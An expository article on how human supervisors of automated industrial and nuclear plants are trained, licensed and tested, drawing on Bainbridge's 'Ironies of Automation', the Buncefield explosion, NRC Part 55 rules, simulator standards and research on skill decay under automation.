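# Training Human Supervisors of Automated and Autonomous Industrial Systems

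## What a supervisor of an automated plant does

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and electricity grids run most of the time under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and computers compare each measurement with a target and adjust valves, pumps and heaters to reduce the difference. People in a control room set the targets, start and stop the plant, monitor it while it runs, and step in when something fails. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The person who does it is called a supervisor or an operator, whatever their rank. An airline pilot using the autopilot does much the same work, as does someone ashore monitoring a crewless ship.

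*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives three reasons why automated plants still have human operators. Automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies. The public will not accept dangerous plants with nobody in charge. Finally, a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves behind the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The job is therefore partly a collection of leftover tasks, and training has to prepare people for it as it is.

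### The layers of a plant

Automatic controllers are the layer closest to the process. Each controller runs a loop in which it reads a sensor, compares the reading with the target (the setpoint) and adjusts a valve accordingly. A large chemical plant can have thousands of these loops, and on an ordinary day they correct most disturbances before anyone notices.

If a measurement still drifts past a threshold, an alarm sounds and a message appears on the operator's screen. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as supervisors of a chemical process, states that the alarm system provides information but takes no corrective action, and that acknowledging an alarm does not change the process. One equipment fault can also set off several alarms at once, so treating each alarm as a separate problem is a mistake. The supervisor has to work out what is causing them.

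Automatic protection backs up the supervisor with equipment that shuts down a process or makes it safe without human action. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes two kinds. A trip detects that the process has left its safe limits and brings it back to a safe state, for instance by closing a feed valve. An interlock prevents a person or controller from taking an action that might create a hazard.

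The same guidance gives rough reliability figures for the layers. For an ordinary control system, a company can claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An operator who must take a safety action is assumed to fail one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These are planning figures, not measurements of any crew, but they imply that this regulator will credit training, together with better alarms and instructions, with at most a tenfold reduction in operator failures. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator as one component in a chain that runs from a sensor and an alarm, through the operator, to a valve or switch. A company can claim that such a chain cuts the risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more,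 it must manage the chain as a full safety system.

If a controller fails once in ten years, the operator misses one such failure in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred, multiplying these figures gives about one accident in 10,000 years. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and even one shared sensor breaks that assumption. HSE therefore wants protective systems separate from the control system.

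### A level sensor that sticks

A vessel receives liquid from an upstream unit and releases it through an outlet valve at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, and a controller keeps the vessel half full by opening the valve a little when the reading rises above 50 per cent and closing it a little when the reading falls below that.

One night the sensor sticks at 50 per cent. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the vessel is half full. Then the upstream unit sends more liquid. The true level rises, but the reading stays at 50, which equals the setpoint, so the controller has no error to correct and leaves the valve where it was. More liquid now enters than leaves, and the vessel will overflow after a time that depends on the free space and the size of the imbalance. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor, it does not sound. Unless somebody notices the problem without an alarm, the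 operator no longer provides the tenfold reduction in the calculation above, and the accident happens once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

Everything in this story except the sensor works as designed. The controller can hide other faults, an effect Bainbridge called "camouflage". If the vessel leaks slowly while the sensor is working, the controller gradually closes the outlet valve to hold the level, and the level display looks normal until the valve is fully closed.

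### From watching to checking

The supervisor's work has a natural order: monitoring the plant, detecting a problem, diagnosing it, choosing a response, acting, and checking the result. Other sources divide the work differently, though the differences matter little for the vessel. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for analysing human error separates detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and places checking within detection. A text from the US Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) puts planning and programming the automation before monitoring, and learning from experience after intervention.

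Monitoring means looking over the displays with some idea of what they ought to show. A supervisor who checks only whether each number is within its limits will find nothing wrong here, because the only incorrect reading is the level, which shows the expected 50 per cent.

NRC distinguishes cues that grab attention, such as alarms, from cues that people catch only by careful monitoring, searching or comparing. The vessel gives only the second kind, which makes detection hard. The level trace is suspiciously flat, since a real liquid surface wobbles. The inflow has also risen, but the outlet valve has not moved. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but the combination is, because a working controller would have opened the valve by now.

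The supervisor next has to diagnose the cause, and the evidence so far fits several explanations. The level sensor may have stuck. The inflow meter may be reading high, so that the level really is steady and nothing is wrong with the vessel. Or the extra liquid may be escaping through a drain that somebody left open. To tell which is right, the supervisor needs another observation, such as the reading from the flow meter on the upstream unit, the pressure at the bottom of the vessel, or a reading by a colleague outside of the gauge on the vessel's wall. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes operators at this stage drawing on knowledge of which process variables drive which others, past trends, experience of the particular plant, and documents such as piping diagrams, control logic and alarm logs. For the vessel, the essential knowledge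 is the simple balance that liquid that goes in and does not come out is still inside.

A supervisor can choose an action before being certain of the cause. Cutting the inflow is safe under all three explanations, though it may disrupt the upstream unit. Opening the outlet valve wide is right if the sensor has stuck but wrong if the inflow meter is at fault, because it would then drain a vessel that was working normally and perhaps run a pump dry.

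To lower the level, the supervisor has to switch the loop to manual and move the valve by hand. A supervisor might instead enter a lower setpoint and leave the controller in automatic. The stuck reading can never reach the new setpoint, so a controller of the usual type, which adds up error over time, would keep opening the valve until it was fully open.

Finally, the supervisor checks that the action worked. Because the level display is faulty, this check must use an instrument that does not share the fault.

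Something similar happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005, although the tank there was being filled with petrol on purpose, so no controller was holding its level. According to *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, the level display for Tank 912 stopped changing at 03:05 while petrol kept coming in. Three alarms used the same gauge, so they stayed silent, and the control room staff routinely relied on alarms. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and soon after 06:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

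Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* reports that shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of the pipelines serving the depot also rose, from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, without the supervisors' knowledge. The staff did know that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck so often that operators timed the filling of tanks with alarm clocks, according to a diagram of the accident's causes by the JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This was a sensible check, since the filling time can be calculated from the tank's size and the flow rate, but it fails when somebody elsewhere changes the rate. The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge reading went flat, so slow human reactions had little to do with the accident.

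### Three things a supervisor needs

To catch the stuck sensor and recover from it, a supervisor needs manual control skill, knowledge of the process, and awareness of its current state. People can have any of these without the others.

Manual control skill is the ability to bring the level down by hand without overshooting. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Knowledge of the process let the supervisor reason from flows to level and list the possible explanations. This knowledge is general and applies on any shift.

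Awareness of the present state means knowing the particulars of a given night, such as that the inflow rose twenty minutes ago, that the outlet valve is usually open further at this rate, and that a maintenance crew worked on the gauge yesterday. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A course can't supply this awareness in advance, but it can teach the habit of seeking it. Most of the debate about training starts from Bainbridge's larger argument that automation erodes all three in the people it depends on.

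Training also divides faults into practised ones, which the trainee has met in training, and novel ones, which the trainee has not. The division depends on the person's training history, not on how rare or complicated the fault is. A stuck level sensor is practised for an operator who has seen one on a simulator and novel for a colleague who has not. The staff at Buncefield had often met the fault at work, which is different from having rehearsed a response to it.

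*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) observes that established automatic methods for handling faults depend on fault models and switching rules that engineers specify beforehand. Human operators therefore still diagnose the problem and reconfigure the plant when an upset is new or when several coincide. An instructor can rehearse any of the specified faults with a trainee, but cannot rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated.

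### Automated, autonomous, cyber-physical

An automated system carries out control actions by fixed rules set in advance. An autonomous system also chooses among courses of action without waiting for a person. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. Müller, Müller and colleagues (2021) reviewed about 200 publications for *Industrial autonomous systems* and found no agreed definition of an autonomous system. They also complained that some products sold as autonomous are only highly automated. They define an autonomous system as one that reaches its set objectives without outside intervention, even when conditions are uncertain. Such a system may change its intermediate goals but not its overall ones.

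The vessel's controller is automated. A trip that closes the feed valve is also automated, even though it acts without an operator's approval, because engineers fixed its single response when they designed it. An autonomous system might compare the flows with the level reading, stop relying on the level sensor, estimate the level from the flows instead, and then either throttle the inflow or carry on. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, sets out a scale for process plants from 0 to 5. In its example, operators at level 2 monitor the process and intervene when necessary. At level 5, the plant switches to backup sensors or other control modes when key instruments fail, and keeps running until the next planned shutdown. The example company is imagined and the scale is a planning aid, so they describe what some in the industry hope to achieve.

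"Cyber-physical" is a broader word that covers both sorts. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, defines such systems as engineered networks of interacting physical and computational parts. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* includes people among the parts. In the vessel example, the liquid, pipes and valve are physical, and the reading, setpoint and controller's arithmetic are computational. The word is useful because it draws attention to the connection between the physical and computational parts. The level in the computer normally matches the level in the vessel, but the stuck sensor makes them differ.

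### The question and three answers

The vessel fills slowly enough for a person to work through all six steps, from monitoring to checking, but many systems leave less time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that autonomous systems operate faster than human reaction and often decide in ways people struggle to understand, so that direct supervision becomes impossible. The difficulty is that a person may need more time to detect, diagnose and act on a problem than is available before harm occurs. There are three possible answers to the question of whether training can prepare someone for this. One is that better training can, because practice on realistic simulators makes people quicker and helps them recognise trouble earlier. Another is that engineers must redesign the system so that it makes decisions by methods and at a pace that a supervisor can follow. The third is to leave all time-critical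 decisions to automatic equipment and train supervisors for other duties, such as setting goals, judging when the plant should run at all, and recovering it afterwards.

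## How operators are trained and tested today

In the United States, anyone who works the controls of a nuclear reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless they are a trainee working under a licensed operator. A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other operators. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a licence is valid at only one facility and expires after six years. The licensing rules, known as Part 55, are this section's main example because they are public and unusually detailed. The rules for electricity grids and chemical plants leave more to the employer.

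### Starting from the job

Part 55 builds on the systems approach to training, a method the US military developed for its own courses. The company analyses the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs the training around those objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the programme based on how people later perform at work. The NRC's regulations require this approach, according to its draft guidance for the staff who review these programmes (NRC, 2026).

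Analysts commonly rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency to help decide how to train operators for it. In a pressurised-water reactor, for example, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water in large vessels called steam generators, and a controller holds the level in each one by adjusting a feedwater valve. Responding to a failed level sensor is fairly hard, important and seldom needed on shift, so it belongs in both initial and refresher training. Filling in the hourly log is easy and frequent, so a trainee can learn it at work.

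The analysts then write a testable objective that includes the conditions, the action and the standard. For the failed sensor, it might read: with the reactor at full power and one level channel failed high, take manual control of feedwater and restore the level without causing a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown). Two instructors watching the same trainee should agree on whether the trainee met the objective.

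Job analysis can't list unanticipated faults, so a training programme based on it prepares operators for them only through general objectives about how the plant works. Emergency training is also harder to revise, because serious emergencies are rare. A training department can learn from everyday work how well operators run the plant, but it has to judge emergency training mostly by simulator performance and reports of events elsewhere.

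### From classroom to licence

Initial training usually takes one to two years. Trainees study reactor physics, heat transfer and the plant's systems in a classroom, then divide their time between the simulator and shifts alongside licensed operators. The NRC used to test general theory in a separate examination. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the theory questions are now part of each site's own written examination.

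An applicant must also have operated the controls during at least five significant changes in the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, how strongly the chain reaction tends to speed up or slow down). Applicants get few chances to do this at a reactor that runs at full power for months, so the NRC changed its rules to let them practise these changes on a simulator of their own plant and count them towards the requirement (NRC, 2001).

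The licence examination has a written part and an operating test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.41 Written examination* (2011) bases the questions partly on learning objectives from the company's own job analysis. Under the NRC's examination standards, an operator answers 75 multiple-choice questions, a senior operator answers 25 more, and the pass mark is 80 per cent.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the operating test consists of a plant walk-through and a session on a simulator or, if the NRC approves, on the plant itself. On the walk-through, the candidate carries out or talks through single tasks, such as starting a pump from a local panel. Examiners mark certain steps as critical, and a candidate who misses one fails the task. On the simulator, candidates work as a crew, but examiners grade each person. According to the NRC's 2026 presentation, graders now weigh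 mistakes in the operating test more closely by their importance to safety.

Passing the examination is good evidence that a person can handle a sample of practised faults on a replica of the plant. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle novel faults, because the examination and the training are based on the same job analysis.

### What makes a simulator acceptable

Simulators vary in breadth (how many of the plant's systems they include) and depth (how closely each system behaves like the real one). A full-scope simulator is broad and deep, and connects a replica of the control room to the computer model. A part-task simulator may cover a single system in depth. A generic simulator represents a typical plant rather than the trainee's own, so it can teach how a distillation column responds to more heat, but not where the controls are in the trainee's plant.

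A draft NRC guide allows all of these into the licensing system to some degree, including part-task and limited-scope devices that the agency approves case by case. The usual choice is a "plant-referenced" simulator, which models one particular plant, copies its control consoles and lets the crew use its procedures. *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* (eCFR) requires a company to ask for approval if it wants to examine candidates on anything else.

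The NRC's published rule requires plant-referenced simulators to respond as expected to the operator's actions and to the normal, transient and accident conditions they were designed to simulate. They must also have enough scope and fidelity for the tasks in the operating test and for the 27 manoeuvres and faults listed in the rules on refresher training.

ANSI/ANS-3.5, an American Nuclear Society standard, covers what a simulator must include and how its owner should test it. In April 2026 the NRC opened a revised guide on simulators to comment (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). The draft endorses the 2018 edition of the standard, according to PolicyRisk's summary for businesses, *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026).

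A simulator is easiest to test in steady operation, because engineers can compare its temperatures and pressures with readings from the real control room. They may also have recordings of a real reactor trip. For the later stages of an emergency, they often have no plant data because the plant has never reached those conditions. In its answers to questions about simulators, the NRC accepts that detailed comparisons may not be practical at that point. It expects experts to confirm that the main parameters moved in the right direction, that no alarm or automatic action was missing, and that no alarm sounded unexpectedly.

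This check is reasonable but loose. A model in which the steam generator emptied at half the real speed could pass it, because the level would still fall and the alarms would still sound. A crew trained on that model would learn that it had twice as long as it really had before the generator emptied. Testing the model against engineering calculations might catch the error. But if the calculations are based on the same mistaken idea of the plant that the experts hold, crews will learn the mistake from a simulator that seems realistic.

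Before 2001, companies had to certify their simulators to the NRC and regularly report any test failures they had not corrected. A 2001 rule ended both requirements, but companies must still test their simulators and correct discrepancies.

### Inside a simulator session

A crew of four or five people runs through a scenario that lasts an hour or two. The instructor first briefs them as if handing over a shift, telling them that the reactor is at full power, one pump is out for maintenance, and a routine test is due later, but not what will go wrong. The crew then walks along the panels to learn the state of the plant, as Bainbridge's operators did at greater length when they came in early.

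The instructor, in a booth behind the control room, makes a level sensor on one steam generator fail high. The controller reads the water level as too high and closes the feedwater valve, so the true level falls. This fault is easier to detect than the stuck sensor in the vessel. An alarm sounds, and the failed indicator goes to the top of its scale while the other level indicators on the same steam generator go down. Feedwater flow also drops below steam flow, which confirms that the steam generator is losing water.

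The operator at that panel announces the failure, switches the valve to manual and opens it until feedwater flow matches steam flow. The senior operator confirms the diagnosis, opens the written procedure for a failed instrument and asks a colleague to check each step. The crew then has to select a working sensor for the controller and look up how long the plant may run with one sensor out of service. If the crew is too slow, the automatic protection shuts down the reactor because the water level is too low. Throughout, the instructor plays everyone outside the room and answers the telephone as a maintenance technician or a field operator.

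Once the plant is stable, the instructor usually adds a bigger problem. A steam generator tube might break and leak radioactive water from the reactor side into the steam side. The reactor trips and the crew moves into its emergency operating procedures.

The instructor then freezes the model and debriefs the crew. A log of every switch movement and alarm leaves little doubt about what happened and when, but it doesn't record why the operators acted as they did. An operator may have opened the valve because the flows did not match, or because the last three sessions began with a failed level sensor and they expected another. A good instructor asks what each person believed at that moment and which reading led them to believe it, since an operator who was right out of habit may be wrong when the cause is different.

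Simulator sessions test diagnosis and action better than they test detection, because the crew knows that something will fail within the hour. On real night shifts, nothing may fail for months, and the supervisor has to notice that a trace has gone flat when nothing else on the screen looks wrong. An instructor can run long, uneventful sessions, but simulator time is expensive and few companies would want to use much of it that way.

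### Procedures for when the cause is unclear

Emergency operating procedures used to be event-based, meaning that each covered a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a reactor coolant leak. The crew first decided which accident was under way and then opened the matching procedure. This was quick when the diagnosis was right, because the steps led straight to the repair or isolation needed.

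A crew that misdiagnosed the accident followed the wrong steps. Two failures at once might match no procedure, or match two with opposite instructions, and an unforeseen accident had no procedure. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, meaning measured conditions such as pressure, temperature and water level.

In the version for reactors of Westinghouse design, a crew member keeps watch on six safety functions, in order of priority:

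1. the chain reaction stays shut down
2. the core stays cool
3. there is somewhere for the heat to go
4. the reactor vessel stays within its pressure and temperature limits
5. the containment building stays sound
6. the reactor has the right amount of coolant

Each function has a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings, and the answers lead to a colour from green to red. If the colour is red, the crew must leave whatever procedure it is following and restore that function.

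Suppose all the steam generators lose feedwater. The third function turns red once the feedwater flow and the steam generator levels are too low. The crew tries the emergency feedwater pumps, then other pumps that could supply the water. If the levels keep falling, the crew cools the reactor directly by injecting water and letting steam out through relief valves. The crew can do all of this without knowing why the feedwater stopped.

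Crews still diagnose faults when using these procedures. After a reactor trip, a Westinghouse crew starts with a common set of checks, and if the symptoms point clearly to a broken tube, the crew goes to a recovery procedure for broken tubes. The safety functions are a backstop in case the diagnosis is wrong. Procedures for boiling-water reactors rely more on symptoms alone, with flowcharts for controlling water level, pressure and power.

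Symptom-based procedures still depend on accurate instrument readings, and they must list the right functions and enough ways to restore them. They suit new faults with familiar effects, but are less effective when a fault also corrupts the instruments, which makes it harder for any crew to handle.

The rewritten procedures also changed what crews rehearse. Trainees now spend much of their simulator time on recognising when to enter a procedure, when to leave it and who reads out the steps. But the new procedures also changed the task itself, making safety depend less on the crew reaching a fast and correct diagnosis. Crediting post-1979 improvements to training alone therefore requires separating the effect of the instructors from the effect of the procedures they taught.

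### Keeping the licence

Once licensed, operators must keep training and sitting tests. The present system dates from a rule that took effect in May 1987 and introduced requirements for simulator training and for operating tests at simulators (Federal Register, 1994). Under the current rules (eCFR), each requalification programme lasts no more than 24 months, and the next begins promptly after it ends. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. Over a six-year licence, they take at least three written examinations and about six operating tests.

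To stay active, a power-reactor operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague before resuming licensed duties, including a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. An operator who fails a requalification test may have to complete extra training before returning to those duties.

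Part 55 sets no minimum number of simulator hours. Many US plants schedule shifts so that each crew spends roughly one week in every five or six in training, part of it on the simulator.

The regulation lists 27 items that operators should practise. They should practise twelve of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and loss of feedwater. They should practise the other fifteen every two years, including the failure of a nuclear instrument, a control rod in the wrong position and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity. Operators may use a simulator for any item they do not perform at the plant.

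If NRC approves, a company can replace this list, and the related rules on lectures and evaluation, with its own programme based on the systems approach. It can then choose faults based on the job analysis and recent mistakes instead of a schedule from 1987. The company also decides how much time to spend on faults that crews have never seen, and the rule does not require it to spend any. The simulator must still be able to reproduce everything on the list.

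### Grids and process plants

Operators of the North American high-voltage grid work under standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are legally binding in the United States. Standard PER-003 requires grid companies to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Candidates earn the certificate by passing a written examination and keep it through continuing education, some of which must involve simulation. The examination covers grid operation in general, whereas a nuclear licence is specific to one plant.

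PER-005 covers the company's own training and also requires a systematic approach. Each company must list the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, train people for them and verify at least once that each person can do their assigned tasks. When a task changes, the company has six months to verify again. Companies that control parts of the grid where an overload could spread widely must also give emergency training on a simulator or something equivalent. PER-005 does not require anything like the annual operating test.

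The main rule for US chemical plants and refineries that handle large amounts of dangerous substances is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management standard. Employers must train operators in the process and its operating procedures, with emphasis on hazards and emergency shutdown, and repeat the training at least every three years. They must also record how they checked that each operator understood it. OSHA does not license operators or require simulators.

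| | US nuclear reactors | North American grid | US hazardous process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the operator | NRC, for one facility | NERC certificate, plus the employer's checks | The employer |
| Refresher training | Continuous programme of up to 24 months | Continuing education and company training | At least every three years |
| Repeated practical test | Every year | None at a fixed interval | None at a fixed interval |
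| Simulator | Normal for the operating test | Compulsory for some companies | Optional |

Leading process plants train their operators far beyond the legal minimum, some using replicas of their own control rooms. Other plants rely on classroom sessions and guidance from an experienced colleague. Rules also differ by country. *Learning transfer through industrial simulator training*, a study of the petroleum industry, notes that simulator training is mandatory for process operators in Norway.

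Enforcement records show some of the ways companies fall short in training operators. Honeywell's *A New Training Strategy* (1997) reports that training accounted for about 10 per cent of citations under OSHA's standard. Missing or inadequate initial training was the most common offence, followed by problems with refresher training and poor records. The paper adds that most companies no longer had trainers dedicated to building a curriculum. Honeywell sells control systems and training simulators, so it had an interest in finding a gap, and the figures are nearly thirty years old. Citations also cover only breaches that an inspector can document, so an operator whose training records are complete may still be unable to handle a stuck sensor.

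The job is also harder to define in a process plant. Kluge, Nazir and Manca, in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, describe how control loops once ran in the plant or in small local control rooms, where operators were close to the equipment and needed fewer actions to gather information about the process. Advanced control systems spread widely in the 1990s and changed that work. A central operator now depends on a field operator to read a gauge or close a hand valve, so a simulator that contains only the control room trains only the central operator.

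### How well the programmes have been tested

Evaluators commonly assess a training programme by asking trainees and instructors whether it helped, measuring how much trainees improve on the simulator, or checking whether trainees do better at work. Only the last method measures transfer to the job. *Cognitive readiness* (2016), a set of slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, quotes a definition of positive transfer that requires "meaningful changes in work performance".

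In *Designing training for process control simulators*, Kluge, Sauer and colleagues (2009) examined how organisations used simulators, drawing on an exploratory field study and a review of earlier research. Simulator training varied considerably between organisations, and its design often had little basis in theory or evidence. Industries such as oil and nuclear power had used simulators widely, but the researchers found little rigorous work on whether the training methods were effective.

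Kluge and colleagues' review identified several training methods as promising for two kinds of transfer. Temporal transfer means that a skill lasts until the operator needs it, perhaps a year after the course. Adaptive transfer means that the operator can apply the skill to a fault that differs from the practised ones. They presented these methods as candidates for future experiments, so the review is not proof that any of them works in a plant.

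A company could meet every rule in Part 55 and still fall under this criticism. Under the systems approach, it has to derive its objectives from the job and check the results, but it must work out the teaching methods for itself, such as whether ten short scenarios work better than three long ones, or how long to wait before repeating a fault.

Later work has described training more than it has measured its effects. In the Norwegian study of the petroleum industry, researchers interviewed instructors, trainees and managers of simulator centres about which course designs and practices help people apply their learning at work. They note that there are still very few publications on the teaching side of simulator training and that the field has traditionally concentrated on the engineering. Such interviews can show why a course fails, for instance because the simulator no longer matches the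 plant, but they can't measure how much faster or more accurately anyone diagnoses a fault.

Customers describe the same gap to suppliers. An article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, which draws on Honeywell's discussions with users, reports that they complained about training methods but seldom about the quality of the process models. One of the four shortcomings they named was that companies did little to measure performance on the job. Honeywell sells training products, but a supplier has little reason to invent the complaint that nobody knows how well its customers' training works, and the complaint agrees with what the 2009 review found.

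Training is hard to evaluate partly for practical reasons. Serious faults are rare, a plant may have only five or six crews, and no responsible company would leave half of them untrained for comparison. A fairer test would compare two ways of training. A company could randomly assign crews to different forms of debriefing, then give all of them an unfamiliar fault six months later. Instructors who did not know which debriefing each crew had received would score the results. Several plants would have to pool their crews to get a usable number, and the test would still measure only performance on a simulator, but it would give better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

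Because such trials are lacking, people who argue for hands-on training often cite weak figures, such as those in the "learning pyramid", which claims that people retain 5 per cent of what they hear in a lecture and 75 per cent of what they practise. The pyramid is usually attributed to the National Training Laboratories, an American training institute, which has said that it can no longer find the original research. Many versions also credit the educator Edgar Dale, whose 1946 "cone of experience" contained no percentages. No single figure could be right anyway, because retention depends on what people learned, how long ago, and how they are tested. The 75 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that practice beats lectures for teaching someone to control a feedwater valve by hand, though it may well do so.

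### New reactors and AI in the simulator

Operators of a new reactor need training before there is a working plant to learn on. NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers crews who take their first examinations before the reactor has any fuel, and simulators for plants still under construction. At that stage, engineers can compare the simulator only with design calculations, so it is least certain when operators have no other experience of the plant. Once the reactor starts, its owner can compare the simulator with real measurements, and may have to correct both the simulator and some of what the first crews learned.

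On 24 September 2026, the NRC also published a proposed overhaul of its reactor regulations, with comments open until 9 November. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the changes, which would apply to existing and new plants. The NRC released drafts of a new examination standard and another revised simulator guide with the proposal (*Documents for Comment*). Separately, Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, requires a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months (eCFR) and has lighter provisions for reactors that need no operator action to stay safe.

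A language model could help with training by drafting scenarios or playing the maintenance technician on the telephone. Software could also transcribe what the crew says and match it with the simulator's log, so that the instructor can find, for example, the moment when an operator noticed a falling level but didn't tell the others. This would help in the debriefing because the log alone shows what the crew did but not why.

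Scoring tools and AI-written scenarios need different tests. To test a scoring tool, the developer could have experienced instructors grade the same sessions independently, then check whether the tool agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. The test set should include crews who departed from a procedure for good reason, because a tool that only compares actions with written steps would mark them down. An instructor would have to run AI-written scenarios before they are used, since a plausible scenario may include events the plant model cannot simulate correctly.

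Suppliers' figures for instructor hours saved or scenarios produced measure how efficiently training is prepared and delivered, and trainees' ratings measure whether they enjoyed the session or found it useful. To show that operators became better supervisors, a supplier would need to compare crews trained with and without the tool, preferably months later and on a fault that neither group had practised. Benchmarks such as *OperAItor* don't provide this evidence, because they score AI agents doing the supervisor's job, not the people an AI has helped train.

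## The theoretical argument about training and automation

Refresher courses and annual simulator tests are based on the assumption that operators can stay competent at work they seldom do. Bainbridge gave the best-known reasons to doubt this. She argued that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. She supported this with five claims about people and simulators, and training can address some of the problems they describe better than others.

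### Why practice runs out

Skills fade when they aren't used. Operators who stop controlling a process by hand mainly lose their sense of how far to move a valve and when. An operator who has only monitored the process for a year may overcorrect and make it oscillate. They then have to wait after each adjustment to see its effect, and they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own poor control. Because operators mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual at a time when lack of practice has weakened it.

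People learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall what they use often. Without practical exercises, trainees understand little of a classroom lesson and soon forget it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of staff who had once run them by hand. Most of those people have since retired.

Operators need time to build awareness of the plant's current state, because it includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. An experienced operator knows, for example, that a tank will need attention in twenty minutes. Operators who have to act at once must do so on very little information, however well trained they are.

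Bainbridge also argued, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, that it is "impossible" to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. "Impossible" is too strong, since people in such experiments miss more signals as time passes but still catch many. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on somebody spotting one flat trace in the middle of the night. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring must be left to alarms, but that leaves nobody to notice when an alarm fails, as happened at Buncefield. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

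Finally, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. An instructor can surprise a trainee with a rare failure, but only one that somebody has already thought of, and even then nobody may know how the real plant would respond. Written procedures can't cover unknown faults either. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system "to provide intelligence".

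Practice can restore manual skill and knowledge of the process, but it prepares operators only indirectly for unknown faults. It cannot give them knowledge of the plant's current state or keep them alert for eight hours. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

A company may have sound financial reasons to stop training its people when its automation improves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automatic checker to find errors and pays to keep its people skilled enough to find them too. In the paper's worked example, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it is running. Human skill then adds less, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the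 checker first fails, the organisation detects 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent for one that had the weaker checker and kept its people in practice.

These figures illustrate a model and don't measure any real workforce. But the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the problem doesn't depend on carelessness. Retraining that starts after the failure comes too late to protect the first decisions. If people lose 10 per cent of their capability each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, the organisation needs to start with about 37 per cent more capability than its minimum.

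Gan and Gan cite real-world evidence from a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations that found a growth of the relevant kind fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort might explain some of the fall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, claiming that overseeing a system wears down the abilities needed to oversee it.

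### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their manual skill. If managers would not accept this, she said, they had to provide simulator practice instead. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions.

The kind of training needed for diagnosis also depends on the fault. Still pictures of a control panel can teach trainees to recognise a fault that leaves a distinctive pattern once the plant has settled. The stuck level sensor would look normal in a still picture, so trainees would need a simulator that shows the plant changing over time, where they could see the inflow rise while the outlet valve did not move.

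For unknown faults, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Instructors cannot teach properties of the plant that are unknown, but trainees can practise solving problems with the information they have. For example, an instructor might mark trainees on whether they listed more than one explanation and then looked for a reading that would distinguish between them.

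How much to leave to the operator depends on how quickly the failure develops. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes while somebody works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is acceptable. With less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic, provided the training covers every category of failure. If the response takes more actions than a person can complete in the time available, equipment should do some of them.

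Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever the cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. She also wanted equipment to handle any shutdown that is simple and cheap, however much time there is.

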